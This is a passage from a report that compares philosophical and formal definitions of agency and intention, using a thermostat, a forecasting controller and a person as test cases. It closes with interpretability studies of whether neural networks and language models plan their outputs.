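Adlam and colleagues use a similar idea of agency to ask what an agent could be made of. On their account, an agent must be able to build a model of its world, use the model to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility. They argue that a purely quantum system, meaning one that undergoes neither collapse nor decoherence, can't do all of this. Decoherence is the process by which interactions with their surroundings make large objects behave classically.

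The first obstacle is copying. The forecasting controller uses the same data about the house to evaluate each schedule, which is easy because ordinary data can be copied freely. But the no-cloning theorem implies that no quantum operation can perfectly copy an arbitrary unknown state. Suppose that a machine turns |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum operations are linear, so if the machine receives the superposition α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, it must produce

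α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩.

Two real copies would instead be

α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + βα|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩.

These are the same only if α or β is zero. So a purely quantum system can't copy an unknown state from its surroundings into a model, and it can't copy the model to try out several actions. It could move the state into its memory, but that would remove the state from the surroundings it has to act on. Approximate copying is possible, but each copy gets worse as the number of copies grows.

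Adlam and colleagues show that even with unlimited perfect copies, the system couldn't reliably select the better action. Suppose its goal is to produce |0⟩, and it can either leave a state alone or flip it, which swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩. It tries each action on a separate copy, and the results control what it does to a third copy. This works perfectly if the state is definitely |0⟩ or definitely |1⟩.

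Now suppose the state is a superposition that would pass a test for |0⟩ 75% of the time. Leaving it alone is the better action, but the two trials also end in superpositions, so the system doesn't settle on either action. Its result passes the test only 62.5% of the time, which is worse than if it had left the state alone without deliberating.

If a quantum system has advance information about which set of clearly distinguishable states its surroundings will be in, it can copy those states and meet all three conditions. A critic might therefore argue that quantum systems fail the conditions because they lack this information, not because they are quantum. Adlam and colleagues reply that a system with this information is not meaningfully different from a classical one. They accept that agents can exist in a quantum world, since decoherence supplies the states that agents need.

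The argument also doesn't depend on determinism. Adlam and colleagues allow an agent to choose with some randomness, as long as its modelling and selection aren't entirely random. But they raise a difficulty for Robert Kane's view that undetermined events influence a choice throughout the effort to make it. Someone torn between two options may think of a third and need a new model to consider it. It is unclear how she could make one if her brain were already in a superposition of intending the first and intending the second. Chance might instead enter only after she has compared the options, but the luck argument would then apply to that last step.

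### Options that are open to a determined chooser

If the forecasting controller is deterministic, its data and program settle which schedule it will run before it compares the possible schedules. If determinism is true, a person's decision is also settled before she starts to deliberate, so she may seem to have only one option.

Fernandes (2016), in *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, explains why several options nevertheless appear open to her. Something is a "serious possibility" for a person if her other beliefs don't rule it out. On Fernandes's account, she can regard an option as available only if:

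- deciding on it is a serious possibility for her;
- she is practically certain that it will happen if she decides on it;
- its happening is a serious possibility for her;
- it is a serious possibility for her that it won't happen if she doesn't decide on it.

To deliberate, she must also think that she has several available options and that they exclude one another.

The person at the heater doesn't know whether she will turn the knob, but she is confident that she will turn it if she decides to. Fernandes thinks this combination explains why she seems free to choose. Ignorance alone wouldn't explain it, since she may also not know whether it will snow tonight, but deciding that it will snow would give her no reason to expect snow.

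Peter van Inwagen describes a man in a room with two doors who believes that one is locked but doesn't know which. Van Inwagen says the man can't deliberate about which door to leave by, and takes this to support his view that choice requires more than one real possibility. Fernandes reaches the same verdict without that requirement, because whichever door the man considers, he can't be certain that he will leave by it if he decides to. He can still deliberate about which door to try.

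A perfect prediction of what a person will do doesn't prevent her from deliberating if she never hears of it. But if someone she fully trusts tells her that she will turn the knob, leaving it alone is no longer a serious possibility for her, and she has nothing left to deliberate about. Fernandes accepts this consequence. She thinks our evidence limits what we can deliberate about, and that we shouldn't give up a well-supported belief just because it prevents deliberation.

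Fernandes aims to explain only why we seem free. John Locke imagined a man who is carried in his sleep into a room with someone he wants to talk to. He stays gladly, not knowing that the door is locked. It may seem to him that he can leave, but he can't. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) offers a way to explain the difference between seeming able to do something and being able to do it. Someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she believes or wants, whereas a hiker at a junction will go left or right depending on her beliefs and desires. For Schwarz, a decision is available to a person if some possible variation in her beliefs and desires would lead to it. She can do something, in the relevant sense, if an available decision would bring it about.

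On this account, no available decision would get Locke's man out of the room, but Sam could have stayed off the roof. The forecasting controller could have waited too, at least if its probabilities and costs count as beliefs and desires. Schwarz admits that it isn't always clear which variations are possible. For someone terrified of spiders, for instance, wanting to touch one may not be a possible variation. An incompatibilist will also object that Sam needed to be able to stay off the roof with the desires he actually had.

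In *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, Fernandes explains causation in terms of deliberation. She proposes that A causes B if and only if deciding on A for the sake of B, in proper deliberation, would be good evidence of B. Like Woodward's test, this implies that barometer readings don't cause storms, since someone who pushed the needle down to get a storm would have no reason to expect one. But Fernandes objects that Woodward explains control in terms of interventions, so he can't use control to explain why interventions matter to us. On her account, causation matters to us because someone comparing options needs to know what her decision would be evidence of.

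### Acting without comparing

People often act without comparing possible outcomes. A pianist doesn't consider alternative fingerings while she plays a familiar piece, and someone who turns on the heating every evening may do it while thinking about dinner. If every action required a comparison beforehand, and comparing were itself an action, people would have to make infinitely many comparisons before they could do anything.

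Davoody Beni's definition can still count the woman who turns the knob out of habit as an agent, because it requires only the ability to model outcomes, and she could have considered leaving the knob alone. But the definition doesn't explain why turning the knob is something she does, while the widening of her pupils in the dark isn't.

We could ask whether she would still turn the knob if she no longer wanted the result. If she would stop on finding the room already too hot, what she does still depends on what she wants, even though she isn't comparing outcomes. But people also make mistakes like those of the rats acting from habit, as when someone sets off for the office on her day off. She wouldn't choose to go there if she thought about it, but the familiar junction is enough to make her turn.

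In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill describes a standard contrast between responses, which associations can explain, and purposive actions, which normally occur only when they fulfil the agent's purpose. He argues that there are at least two kinds of purposive action, because no single model fits every case. In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley similarly thinks that an animal can have reasons for acting in one context without being able to use them in others. A rat that stops pressing a lever for a food it has come to dislike may have such a reason, even if it can't think about food in any other way.

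Intentional causation therefore doesn't require deliberate choice, as the driver who brakes mid-conversation also shows. The rats in *Stimulus control of habits* are a mixed case. They had to detect the signals to choose the correct lever, and may have represented them. But they kept pressing as before when they came to dislike the pellets, so there is little reason to think a representation of the pellets was still causing them to press.

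## Formal definitions of an agent, tested on the thermostat

To test whether a rat presses a lever in order to get food, psychologists change how much the rat values the food or what pressing the lever does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns the second test into a definition, proposing that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently.

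A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent by this definition. If it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably charge something different. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent. It reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

### Arrows between mechanisms

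The simplest example in the paper is a mouse standing on the middle one of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

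If it goes left, the chance is 0.30, so it should go right.

In an ordinary causal graph of this situation, the mouse's decision D affects its position X, which affects its payoff U. Kenton and colleagues add a "mechanism variable" for each variable, which specifies how that variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanism of D is the mouse's rule for choosing, the mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the ice (p), and the mechanism of U is where the cheese tends to be (q).

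Suppose experimenters change q from 0.9 to 0.1 and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. It will start going left. The change in the cheese's likely location has changed the mouse's rule, so the graph gets an arrow from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D. Making the ice so slippery that p falls below 0.5 would also change the rule. But if the experimenters make both changes at once, with p = 0.25 and q = 0.1, going right is again the better choice, with the same 70% chance of cheese. A mouse that keeps going right may therefore still be adapting, and it takes several experiments to find out whether it is.

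The full procedure for discovering agents has three steps:

1. Take two variables, which may be mechanisms, and hold all the others fixed. Vary the first, and draw an arrow to the second if it changes. Repeat this for every pair.
2. Call an arrow between two mechanisms "terminal" if it passes two tests. It must remain when the variable at its start no longer affects anything else, and it must disappear when the variable at its end no longer affects anything else.
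3. If a terminal arrow runs from one mechanism to another, label the first variable a goal and the second a decision.

The first step is Woodward's test for a direct cause, extended to mechanisms. The second separates ends from means. The mouse's rule changes with the slipperiness of the ice only because the mouse's position affects whether it gets the cheese. If position made no difference to the cheese, the mouse would have no reason to adapt to the ice, so the arrow from the ice is not terminal. The arrow from the payoff is terminal, which gives the correct result that the mouse is deciding where to go in order to get cheese.

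These arrows run against the order of events, since the mouse chooses before it reaches the cheese. Kenton and colleagues note the similarity to Garrabrant's description of agency as the future affecting the past. The future doesn't literally affect the past here either, because the mouse learned on earlier trials where the cheese tends to be.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions. One is that agents respond to every intervention by choosing the best available policy. People often don't, so the proof can guide the procedure's use on people but doesn't guarantee the right answer.

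### The rewired heater

Suppose an electrician rewires the heater so that switching it on removes 3,000 watts of heat from the room. On a night when it is 0 °C outside, the room falls to 19.5 °C and the thermostat's contacts close. They then stay closed, as they did when the thermostat was connected to an air conditioner by mistake. If the unit could keep removing heat at that rate, the room would settle at −30 °C.

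The person at the knob may make the same mistake at first, but she notices that the room is getting colder and turns the knob back. From then on she leaves the unit off on cold nights and may use it in summer. Her rule for using the knob changed because the rewiring changed how the unit affects the room. The thermostat's rule is still "on at 19.5 °C, off at 20.5 °C". Kenton and colleagues consider a heater altered in this way and conclude that an existing thermostat isn't an agent because it won't adapt.

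The forecasting controller adapts only if either it or an engineer can correct its model of the house.

The definition depends on what a system would do if it knew that its actions had different effects. A note is enough to inform the person, and a new number is enough to inform the controller. The bimetallic thermostat can't be informed without rebuilding it, because it has no state that represents what the heater does. When applied to an individual system, the definition is therefore close to a test for intentional causation, although it doesn't mention representation.

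Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. If its designers had known that "on" would cool the room, they would probably have made the contacts close when the strip was too warm. Kenton and colleagues say the same of many AI programs trained by trial and error. Training would have produced a different program if the program's actions had had different effects, but the finished program usually stays the same. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

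The two verdicts are consistent because they concern changes made at different times. Rewiring the heater tonight can't affect a designer who died years ago. He would have designed the thermostat differently only if the heater had worked differently beforehand. In Dretske's terms, the adaptation occurs in the structuring cause of tonight's heating.

Including the creation process also makes the test much easier to pass. If casinos had to pay 40 to 1 on a winning number, they would order roulette wheels with more than 37 pockets, so a wheel together with the casino and its suppliers counts as an agent. That may be acceptable, since this system includes people. But a population of bacteria would also pass if natural selection changed how they swim when swimming had different effects, and this could happen without any bacterium representing those effects. The wider definition therefore covers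 cases that intentional causation doesn't.

The procedure can also fail to distinguish agents that share a goal. Kenton and colleagues apply it to a model in which a person and a robot both try to satisfy the person's preferences. It assigns all the decisions to one agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an error. It might also treat the engineer and the householder as one agent if both only want a warm room. This would match the LessWrong commenter's odd suggestion that the two jointly decide to turn on the heat.

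*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition and describes it as functional rather than phenomenal. A system can meet it by adapting in the right way, whether or not it experiences anything.

### Goals against input-output rules

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, try to identify agents from behaviour alone. A "device" description of a system gives a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs, and an "agent" description gives a goal that its behaviour serves. Any system can be described in both ways, so they ask which kind of description is more probable given the system's behaviour.

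A falling stone is easier to describe as a device. If we say that it wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newtonian physics predicts the parabola directly. The marble is similar, since mechanics predicts how it will roll back and forth before it settles. At the other extreme, one of the neural networks in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can choose strong moves by simply reacting to the board. An exact description of its rule would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal.

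Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat "on the knife edge" between a device and an agent, because the rule "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting".

They make the comparison precise with Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in light of evidence. Before seeing any behaviour, they give the two kinds of description equal probability. The probability that the system is an agent is then

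P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Here M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goals considered, and M_d is its probability averaged over all the rules. The averages are weighted, for example by giving simpler descriptions more weight.

A simplified illustration shows how this works. Suppose an animal in a maze makes ten turns in a row that lead towards food. The hypothesis "it seeks food" gives each of these turns a probability of 0.9, and "it turns at random" gives each a probability of 0.5. The ten turns together have a probability of

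0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 if it seeks food, and 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 if it turns at random.

If the two hypotheses started out equally likely, the goal now has a probability of about 99.7%.

The goal came out nearly certain only because we left out a good rival hypothesis. Suppose all ten turns were to the left, and we add the hypothesis "it always turns left", with the same rate of mistakes, so that it also gives each turn a probability of 0.9. If the three hypotheses started out equally likely, the same ten turns now give the goal a probability of only about 50%. Orseau and colleagues would reserve half of the initial probability for goals and divide the other half between the two rules, which gives the goal about 67%.

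Watching more left turns towards food wouldn't help, because both hypotheses predict them equally well. A better test is to move the food so that the animal has to turn right to reach it, and let the animal discover the change. If it then turns right, the odds of the goal hypothesis relative to the left-turning rule rise ninefold. In the version with three equally likely hypotheses, one such turn raises the probability of the goal hypothesis to about 90%, and a second raises it to nearly 99%.

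The thermostat presents the same problem. In ordinary use, it would switch at the same times whether it was following its rule or pursuing its goal, so watching it for another winter wouldn't change the odds. Rewiring the heater so that it no longer warms the room would distinguish the two. A system that sought 20 °C and could learn would stop switching the unit on in a cold room, while one that followed the rule would keep switching it on. The thermostat keeps switching it on, so this experiment shifts the odds from about even towards its being a device.

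Orseau and colleagues tested their method in a simulation where a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal is to reach one of the balloons, allowing for some mistakes along the way. Each possible rule determines the next move from the last move and the kind of square ahead.

When the triangle went round in circles for 25 steps, the method classified it as a device with a probability that rounds to 1. It did the same when the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, although an observer might say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the method classified it as an agent. The method also classified it as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was so hard to reach that a simple rule was still a worse explanation.

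Finally, the triangle moved at random for 100 steps. Neither kind of description predicted its movement well, but the method gave a 92% probability that the triangle was a device. The category of devices therefore includes both chance processes and simple reactive machines. A thermostat that counts as a device may still differ greatly from a roulette wheel, but this method isn't designed to measure that difference.

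Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. First, when a system has very few possible behaviours, describing its goal can't be much shorter than describing what it does. This is a serious problem for anything that only switches a heater on and off. Second, the method uses only what a system actually does, so it may classify an accidentally perfect object, such as the rock in the pipe, as an agent. The rock seems a weak example, since "it stays where it is" describes it at least as simply as "it tries to hold back the water". But the left-turning animal shows that the general point is right.

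The two definitions also classify AlphaGo's network differently. Orseau and colleagues think there is a strong case for describing it in terms of a goal. But if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the trained network would presumably keep choosing the same moves, so it would fail the test in *Discovering Agents* unless we also counted the training process.

### What the controller intends

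We can identify an agent without knowing which of its effects it was trying to produce. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent.

In their example, Alice waters her plants, which makes them grow. If the plants were guaranteed to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends to make them grow. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it. But he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he does intend to get the money.

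For a single outcome, we can write the test as

E[U | chosen action] ≤ E[U | alternative action, with the outcome guaranteed],

where E[U] is the agent's expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities.

We can apply this to the forecasting controller on the afternoon when it preheats the empty house. Preheating has a penalty of 2, while waiting has an average penalty of 3.5 because the occupant may return to a cold house. Suppose a neighbour has promised to light the stove, so the house will be warm in time even if the controller waits. Waiting would then have a penalty of 0, which is lower than the penalty of 2 for preheating. The controller therefore intends the house to be warm when the occupant returns.

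Preheating also raises the electricity bill. Suppose the bill would go up by the same amount even if the controller waited. Waiting would then have an average penalty of 2 + 3.5 = 5.5, and preheating would still be better. So the higher bill is a foreseen side effect, like the destruction of Alice's car.

Ward and colleagues refine the test in two ways. First, they let us guarantee several outcomes together, because an agent may act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Alice might donate to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, but keep the money if she could get only one of these benefits. Second, they use the smallest set of outcomes that, when guaranteed, removes her reason to donate. This excludes the charity newsletter she will also receive.

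The second refinement is that an agent may intend an outcome in some circumstances and not in others. The controller heats the house without knowing whether the occupant will return. Guaranteeing warmth on the evenings she returns is enough to make waiting as good as heating. On this account, the controller therefore doesn't intend the house to be warm on the evenings she stays away, even though it warms the house then too.

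The test depends on what the agent believes. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and becomes so nervous that he loses control of the car and hits a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Ward and colleagues say that he didn't intentionally cause this death, because he didn't know that the pedestrian was his uncle. They are right, but the test doesn't solve Davidson's problem, because the frightened climber knows who is on the rope. If we treat the loosening of his hand as his chosen action, then under the test he intended the man to fall, since he would have been happy to hold on if the man were going to fall anyway. To avoid this conclusion, we have to say that loosening his hand was not a decision, so we need to know which events are decisions before we can apply the test.

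Ward and colleagues also offer a version that relies only on behaviour, building on the definition of agents by Kenton and colleagues. In this version, a system intends an outcome if it changes its policy when we fix that outcome. They prove that the two versions agree for an ideal agent, which always chooses the best policy under any intervention and switches only when it gains by doing so. They have also applied the behavioural version to AI models.

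The thermostat shows why a policy must be distinguished from behaviour. If another heater keeps the room at 20 °C, the thermostat leaves its own heater off. Its behaviour changes only because the temperature has changed, and its rule for responding to temperature stays the same. A better experiment guarantees a future result. Suppose the room is at 17 °C at five o'clock, and a second heater is certain to bring it to 20 °C by seven. A controller whose only goal is a room at 20 °C at seven, and which has this information, leaves its heater off. The thermostat switches its heater on immediately, because its strip is cold.

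### Whether agency depends on a frame

To run these tests, someone must first decide where the system ends, which variables to include and what counts as a change of policy. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that agency exists only relative to such choices, which they call a reference frame.

They start from the four conditions for agency in work by Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each depends on a frame:

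- An agent needs a boundary. When a person uses a stick, we might count the stick as part of her or as part of her surroundings.
- It must be the source of its actions. A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over isn't the source of its fall, while a bird is the source of its wingbeats. But identifying the source requires a causal model, and the answer can depend on which variables the model contains.
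- It must have a goal. Any behaviour fits some goal, so we need a principle for ruling out the silly ones. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 °C, whatever its input, also fits the goal of setting it to 20 °C.
- It must adapt. A system that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in its output counts, and not adaptive if only a change in its rule does.

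Second, Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on the choice of variables. In their example, the variables are a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if we leave out only the blueprint, and the goal if we leave out only the readings.

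The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the graph is. One common learning program contains an "actor", which selects actions, and a "critic", which estimates how good they are. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in a detailed graph of this program and one in a coarser graph, and they regard both graphs as accurate.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. They have shown that a question such as "Is the thermostat an agent?" is incomplete until someone chooses a frame. They also claim that this choice is arbitrary, which is less clear. But they suggest that we might choose frames by how well those frames help us predict and explain, and if that principle is sound, some frames are better than others.

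Much of the disagreement about the thermostat disappears once we specify which change and which system we mean. The heater's state changes with the temperature, but the thermostat's rule does not change if the heater starts to cool the room. People who accept both facts may still disagree about whether to call the thermostat "adaptive", but they will make the same predictions about it. Similarly, the thermostat alone and the thermostat with its designers are different systems, so one can be an agent even if the other is not.

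### Beliefs that need only be consistent

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, accept that interpretation is part of agency and try to state what makes an interpretation legitimate. They define an agent as a system together with an interpretation of it as solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem that requires acting well without directly seeing the true state of the world.

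The interpretation assigns a belief, in the form of a set of probabilities, to each internal state of the system. If an input moves the system from state m to state m′, the belief assigned to m′ must be the one that Bayes' rule produces from the belief assigned to m and that input. The system's actions must also be the best ones given its beliefs and the goal in the interpretation.

*Agents and Devices* compares descriptions of a system by how well they predict its behaviour. Biehl and Virgo instead assume that we already know the system's internal workings, and ask whether we can interpret them as beliefs and goals.

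A thermostat with a single switching point appears to meet the definition if we interpret closed contacts as certainty that the room is too cold and open contacts as certainty that it is warm enough. As part of this interpretation, we also assume that the strip's readings are always accurate and that the goal is to heat the room exactly when it is too cold. Each new reading then justifies complete certainty, the contacts move to match, and the heater takes the best action given that certainty.

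The same thermostat can't be more or less sure that the room is too cold. Suppose we interpret each of its readings as right only 90% of the time, independently of the others, while the room's state stays the same. Starting from even odds, one cold reading should produce a 90% belief that the room is too cold, and a second should raise it to about 99%. The contacts have only one closed position, so they can't represent both beliefs. This limits which beliefs we can attribute to the thermostat, and it gives a precise sense in which its "beliefs" are cruder than a person's.

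Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent, but not necessarily correct. Whether a system has a legitimate interpretation depends on how it works, not on its surroundings. The thermostat with the rewired heater therefore still counts as an agent, but one that wrongly believes its heater warms the room. By the test in *Discovering Agents*, the same failure shows that the thermostat isn't an agent.

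Both answers have some support. Hershberger's chicks kept running after a food bowl that moved away from them, but that doesn't show that chicks aren't agents, since an animal may be slow to give up a false belief. The thermostat, however, could never give up its "belief" about the heater, because no input would change it. Biehl and Virgo also point out that their definition doesn't depend on how a system came to exist, so it doesn't matter whether an engineer or a scrapyard accident produced the thermostat.

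The definition allows any goal, which is a weakness. If a goal rewards every action equally, every action is optimal, so almost anything seems to qualify as an agent in a trivial sense. The requirement of exact updating, however, may make the definition too strict. People follow Bayes' rule only roughly when they revise their beliefs, so a person may fail the definition under every interesting interpretation, while the thermostat meets it easily. Biehl and Virgo chose their conditions for precision and don't claim that these conditions describe living organisms well.

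### A necessary condition for agency

Some researchers want a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that if agency depends on an observer's frame, it can't be an objective feature of a system. They also distrust definitions based only on behaviour, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They sort systems into three classes by how they turn an input I into an output R:

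- Class I systems react without memory. They may amplify the input or add noise, but otherwise we could work out the input from the output: R = αI + noise.
- Class II systems have an internal state, so past inputs can affect the output, but the transformation T follows a fixed rule: R = T[I] + noise.
- Class III systems change the transformation itself in response to their earlier outputs: Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ).

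Kagan and colleagues argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III isn't enough. One of their examples of a Class III system is an electronic component that gradually adjusts its sensitivity in response to its recent activity, which need not be considered an agent.

Kagan and colleagues put the thermostat in Class I, which is hard to defend for the bimetallic one, whose state at 20 °C depends on whether the room has been cooling or warming. They treat such dependence on the past as a sign of memory, which belongs in Class II. We also can't work out the room's temperature from the heater being on. They even list a type of on-off thermostat among their Class II examples. The thermostat they simulate switches according to an outside signal that is independent of its input, which makes it more like a heater on a timer. None of this affects their main conclusion about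 thermostats, since a Class II system would also fail their condition.

The boundary between Class II and Class III is more important and less secure. The hierarchy's adaptive component has two quantities that change slowly and alter its response, but these quantities follow fixed equations. If we count them as part of the component's internal state, the whole component obeys one fixed rule and seems to belong in Class II. Whether the rule has changed depends on what we count as the rule and what we count as the state. This is very close to what Abel and colleagues say about adaptivity, so the hierarchy still has the dependence on a frame that its authors reject.

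The condition may also be too strict. A forecasting controller with a fixed program and a fixed model of the house never changes its rule, but it compares the predicted results of several schedules and chooses the best. If comparing represented outcomes is enough for a limited kind of agency, a Class II system can be an agent. Someone who thinks an agent must be able to learn from its mistakes will agree with Kagan and colleagues.

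### Verdicts on the six systems

The table applies these definitions to the six systems from the beginning. An asterisk marks a verdict reached in this report where the original paper gives none. Abel and colleagues' definition has no column because it gives no verdict until someone chooses a frame.

| System | Kenton and colleagues: is it an agent? | Orseau and colleagues: agent or device? | Ward and colleagues: does it intend a warm room? | Biehl and Virgo: does it have a consistent interpretation as an agent? | Kagan and colleagues: does it meet the necessary condition? |
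|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | No* | Device | No* | At least a trivial one* | No* |
| Roulette ball | No* | Device* | No* | At least a trivial one* | No* |
| Marble in a bowl | No* | Device* | No* | At least a trivial one* | No* |
| Bimetallic thermostat | Not alone, but yes with its designers | On the knife edge | No* | Yes, with a simple model of the room* | No |
| Forecasting controller | Yes, if it can learn that its actions have different effects* | Agent* | Yes, when it preheats for the occupant* | Yes, if it follows Bayes' rule exactly* | Only if it revises its own model* |
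| Person at the knob | Yes | Agent* | Yes* | Perhaps only a trivial one* | Yes |

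## Whether AI systems act through representations of outcomes

We know that the forecasting controller compares outcomes before it acts, because an engineer programmed it to. A modern AI system is instead produced by training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the system does well at its task. Researchers then have to work out how it does so. But they have a great advantage over psychologists, because they can read every number inside the system while it runs and change some while leaving the rest alone.

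For evidence that such a system acts through representations of outcomes, researchers would need to find an inner state that stands for an outcome the system has not yet produced. They would also need to alter that state alone and see the behaviour change as they would expect from the new content. Finding the state isn't enough, because a state can carry information that the system never uses.

### A network that plans its moves

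In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that had learned to play on an eight-by-eight board with four boxes. Its designers gave it no model of the game, and it learned from rewards over 250 million steps of play.

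Bush and colleagues guessed that the network might represent, for each square, whether it would later push a box off that square and in which direction. They tested this with linear probes, which predict such facts from weighted sums of a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. The activation-based predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps before its first move, the extra computation made the routes more accurate predictions of its later actions.

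They then altered the routes. In specially built levels, the network could take either a short path or a longer one, and it normally took the short one. To change this, they added a vector from the probe to the activations:

g′ = g + w.

Here g is the activation at one square, and w is the direction in the activations that the probe associates with a concept such as "a box will leave this square to the right". They added the vector for "never" along the short path and the vector for the appropriate direction of movement at the start of the long one. The paths were for the player in 200 levels and for a box in another 200. As a control, they used vectors of similar size from untrained probes. The table gives the percentage of levels that the network solved by the long path.

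| Layer of the network altered | Player's path, trained probe | Player's path, untrained probe | Box's path, trained probe | Box's path, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The untrained vectors gave very uneven results, but the difference is large, especially in the third layer. The researchers altered only a few squares, yet in the examples they show, the network's decoded plan then followed the rest of the long path. This counts against the objection that the vectors push the player without changing any plan. The result also fits the definition of intentional causation, since a state that represents a future push helps to bring that push about. The general doubt about whether content has any effect beyond that of its physical carrier applies to the network as much as to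 a brain.

The evidence that the network also evaluates its plans is weaker. It consists mainly of examples in which a decoded route runs into a problem and the network replaces it with a better one. The interventions changed the route, not the value of solving the puzzle, so they don't repeat the devaluation test psychologists use on rats.

### Rhymes chosen before the line is written

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, writes a rhyming poem, it looks for a rhyme before it reaches the end of the line.

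A language model followed a first line about someone who saw a carrot "and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit", which are patterns of activity that researchers can match with recognisable concepts, were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Lindsey and colleagues found these features by building a more readable approximation of the model, then tested them by intervening on the model itself.

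When researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit" in a language model, the model wrote towards "habit" instead, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. When they suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green", the model tended to end the line with "green". This change had an effect only at the line break. They also added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. In one poem, the model had followed a line about moonlight with one ending in "night", but with "green" added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

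This meets both requirements for a modest outcome, a word that the model will write a few words later. The feature for "rabbit" becomes active before the word appears anywhere in the text, so it can't be a trace of a word already there. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned in the others, or their tools may have missed the plan. They say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as a measure of how common they are.

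Results from other models are mixed. *What’s the plan?* (2026) reports that steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations, changed planned words in 23 openly available models. Some tests used questions rather than rhymes. A model that plans to answer "elephant" has to write "an" first, and steering also changed earlier words like this one.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined three families of models and could decode information about the coming rhyme at the line break in all of them. They then used activation patching, which replaces an activation with one recorded while the model processed a different text. Only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on the information at the line break to produce the rhyme. In that model, the influence passed from the first line's rhyme word to the line break about thirty layers in.

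These results may be compatible. Steering can push a model into a stronger state than it would normally enter, so it shows that the model can respond to such a state. Patching uses states the model produces by itself, so it better tests what ordinarily determines the rhyme. For most of the models Ma and Rui tested, the information at the line break may therefore be like the length of the iron railing, which varies with temperature but controls nothing.

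### From planned words to goals

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) study a wider range of states than the small goal of making a rhyme, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they find a direction in the activations that makes the model more disposed to say that word, now or later. They can then swap one word's direction for another's without changing the rest of the activation.

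In one couplet, the model was about to end a line with "coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" at every position in the text made it write "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme. In another test, the prompt described a series of choices between A and B and said that the last choice, A, had made the model either happy or sad. Depending on the result, words such as "repeat" or "switch" became prominent inside the model. Swapping them made the model choose B after the happy result and A after the sad one.

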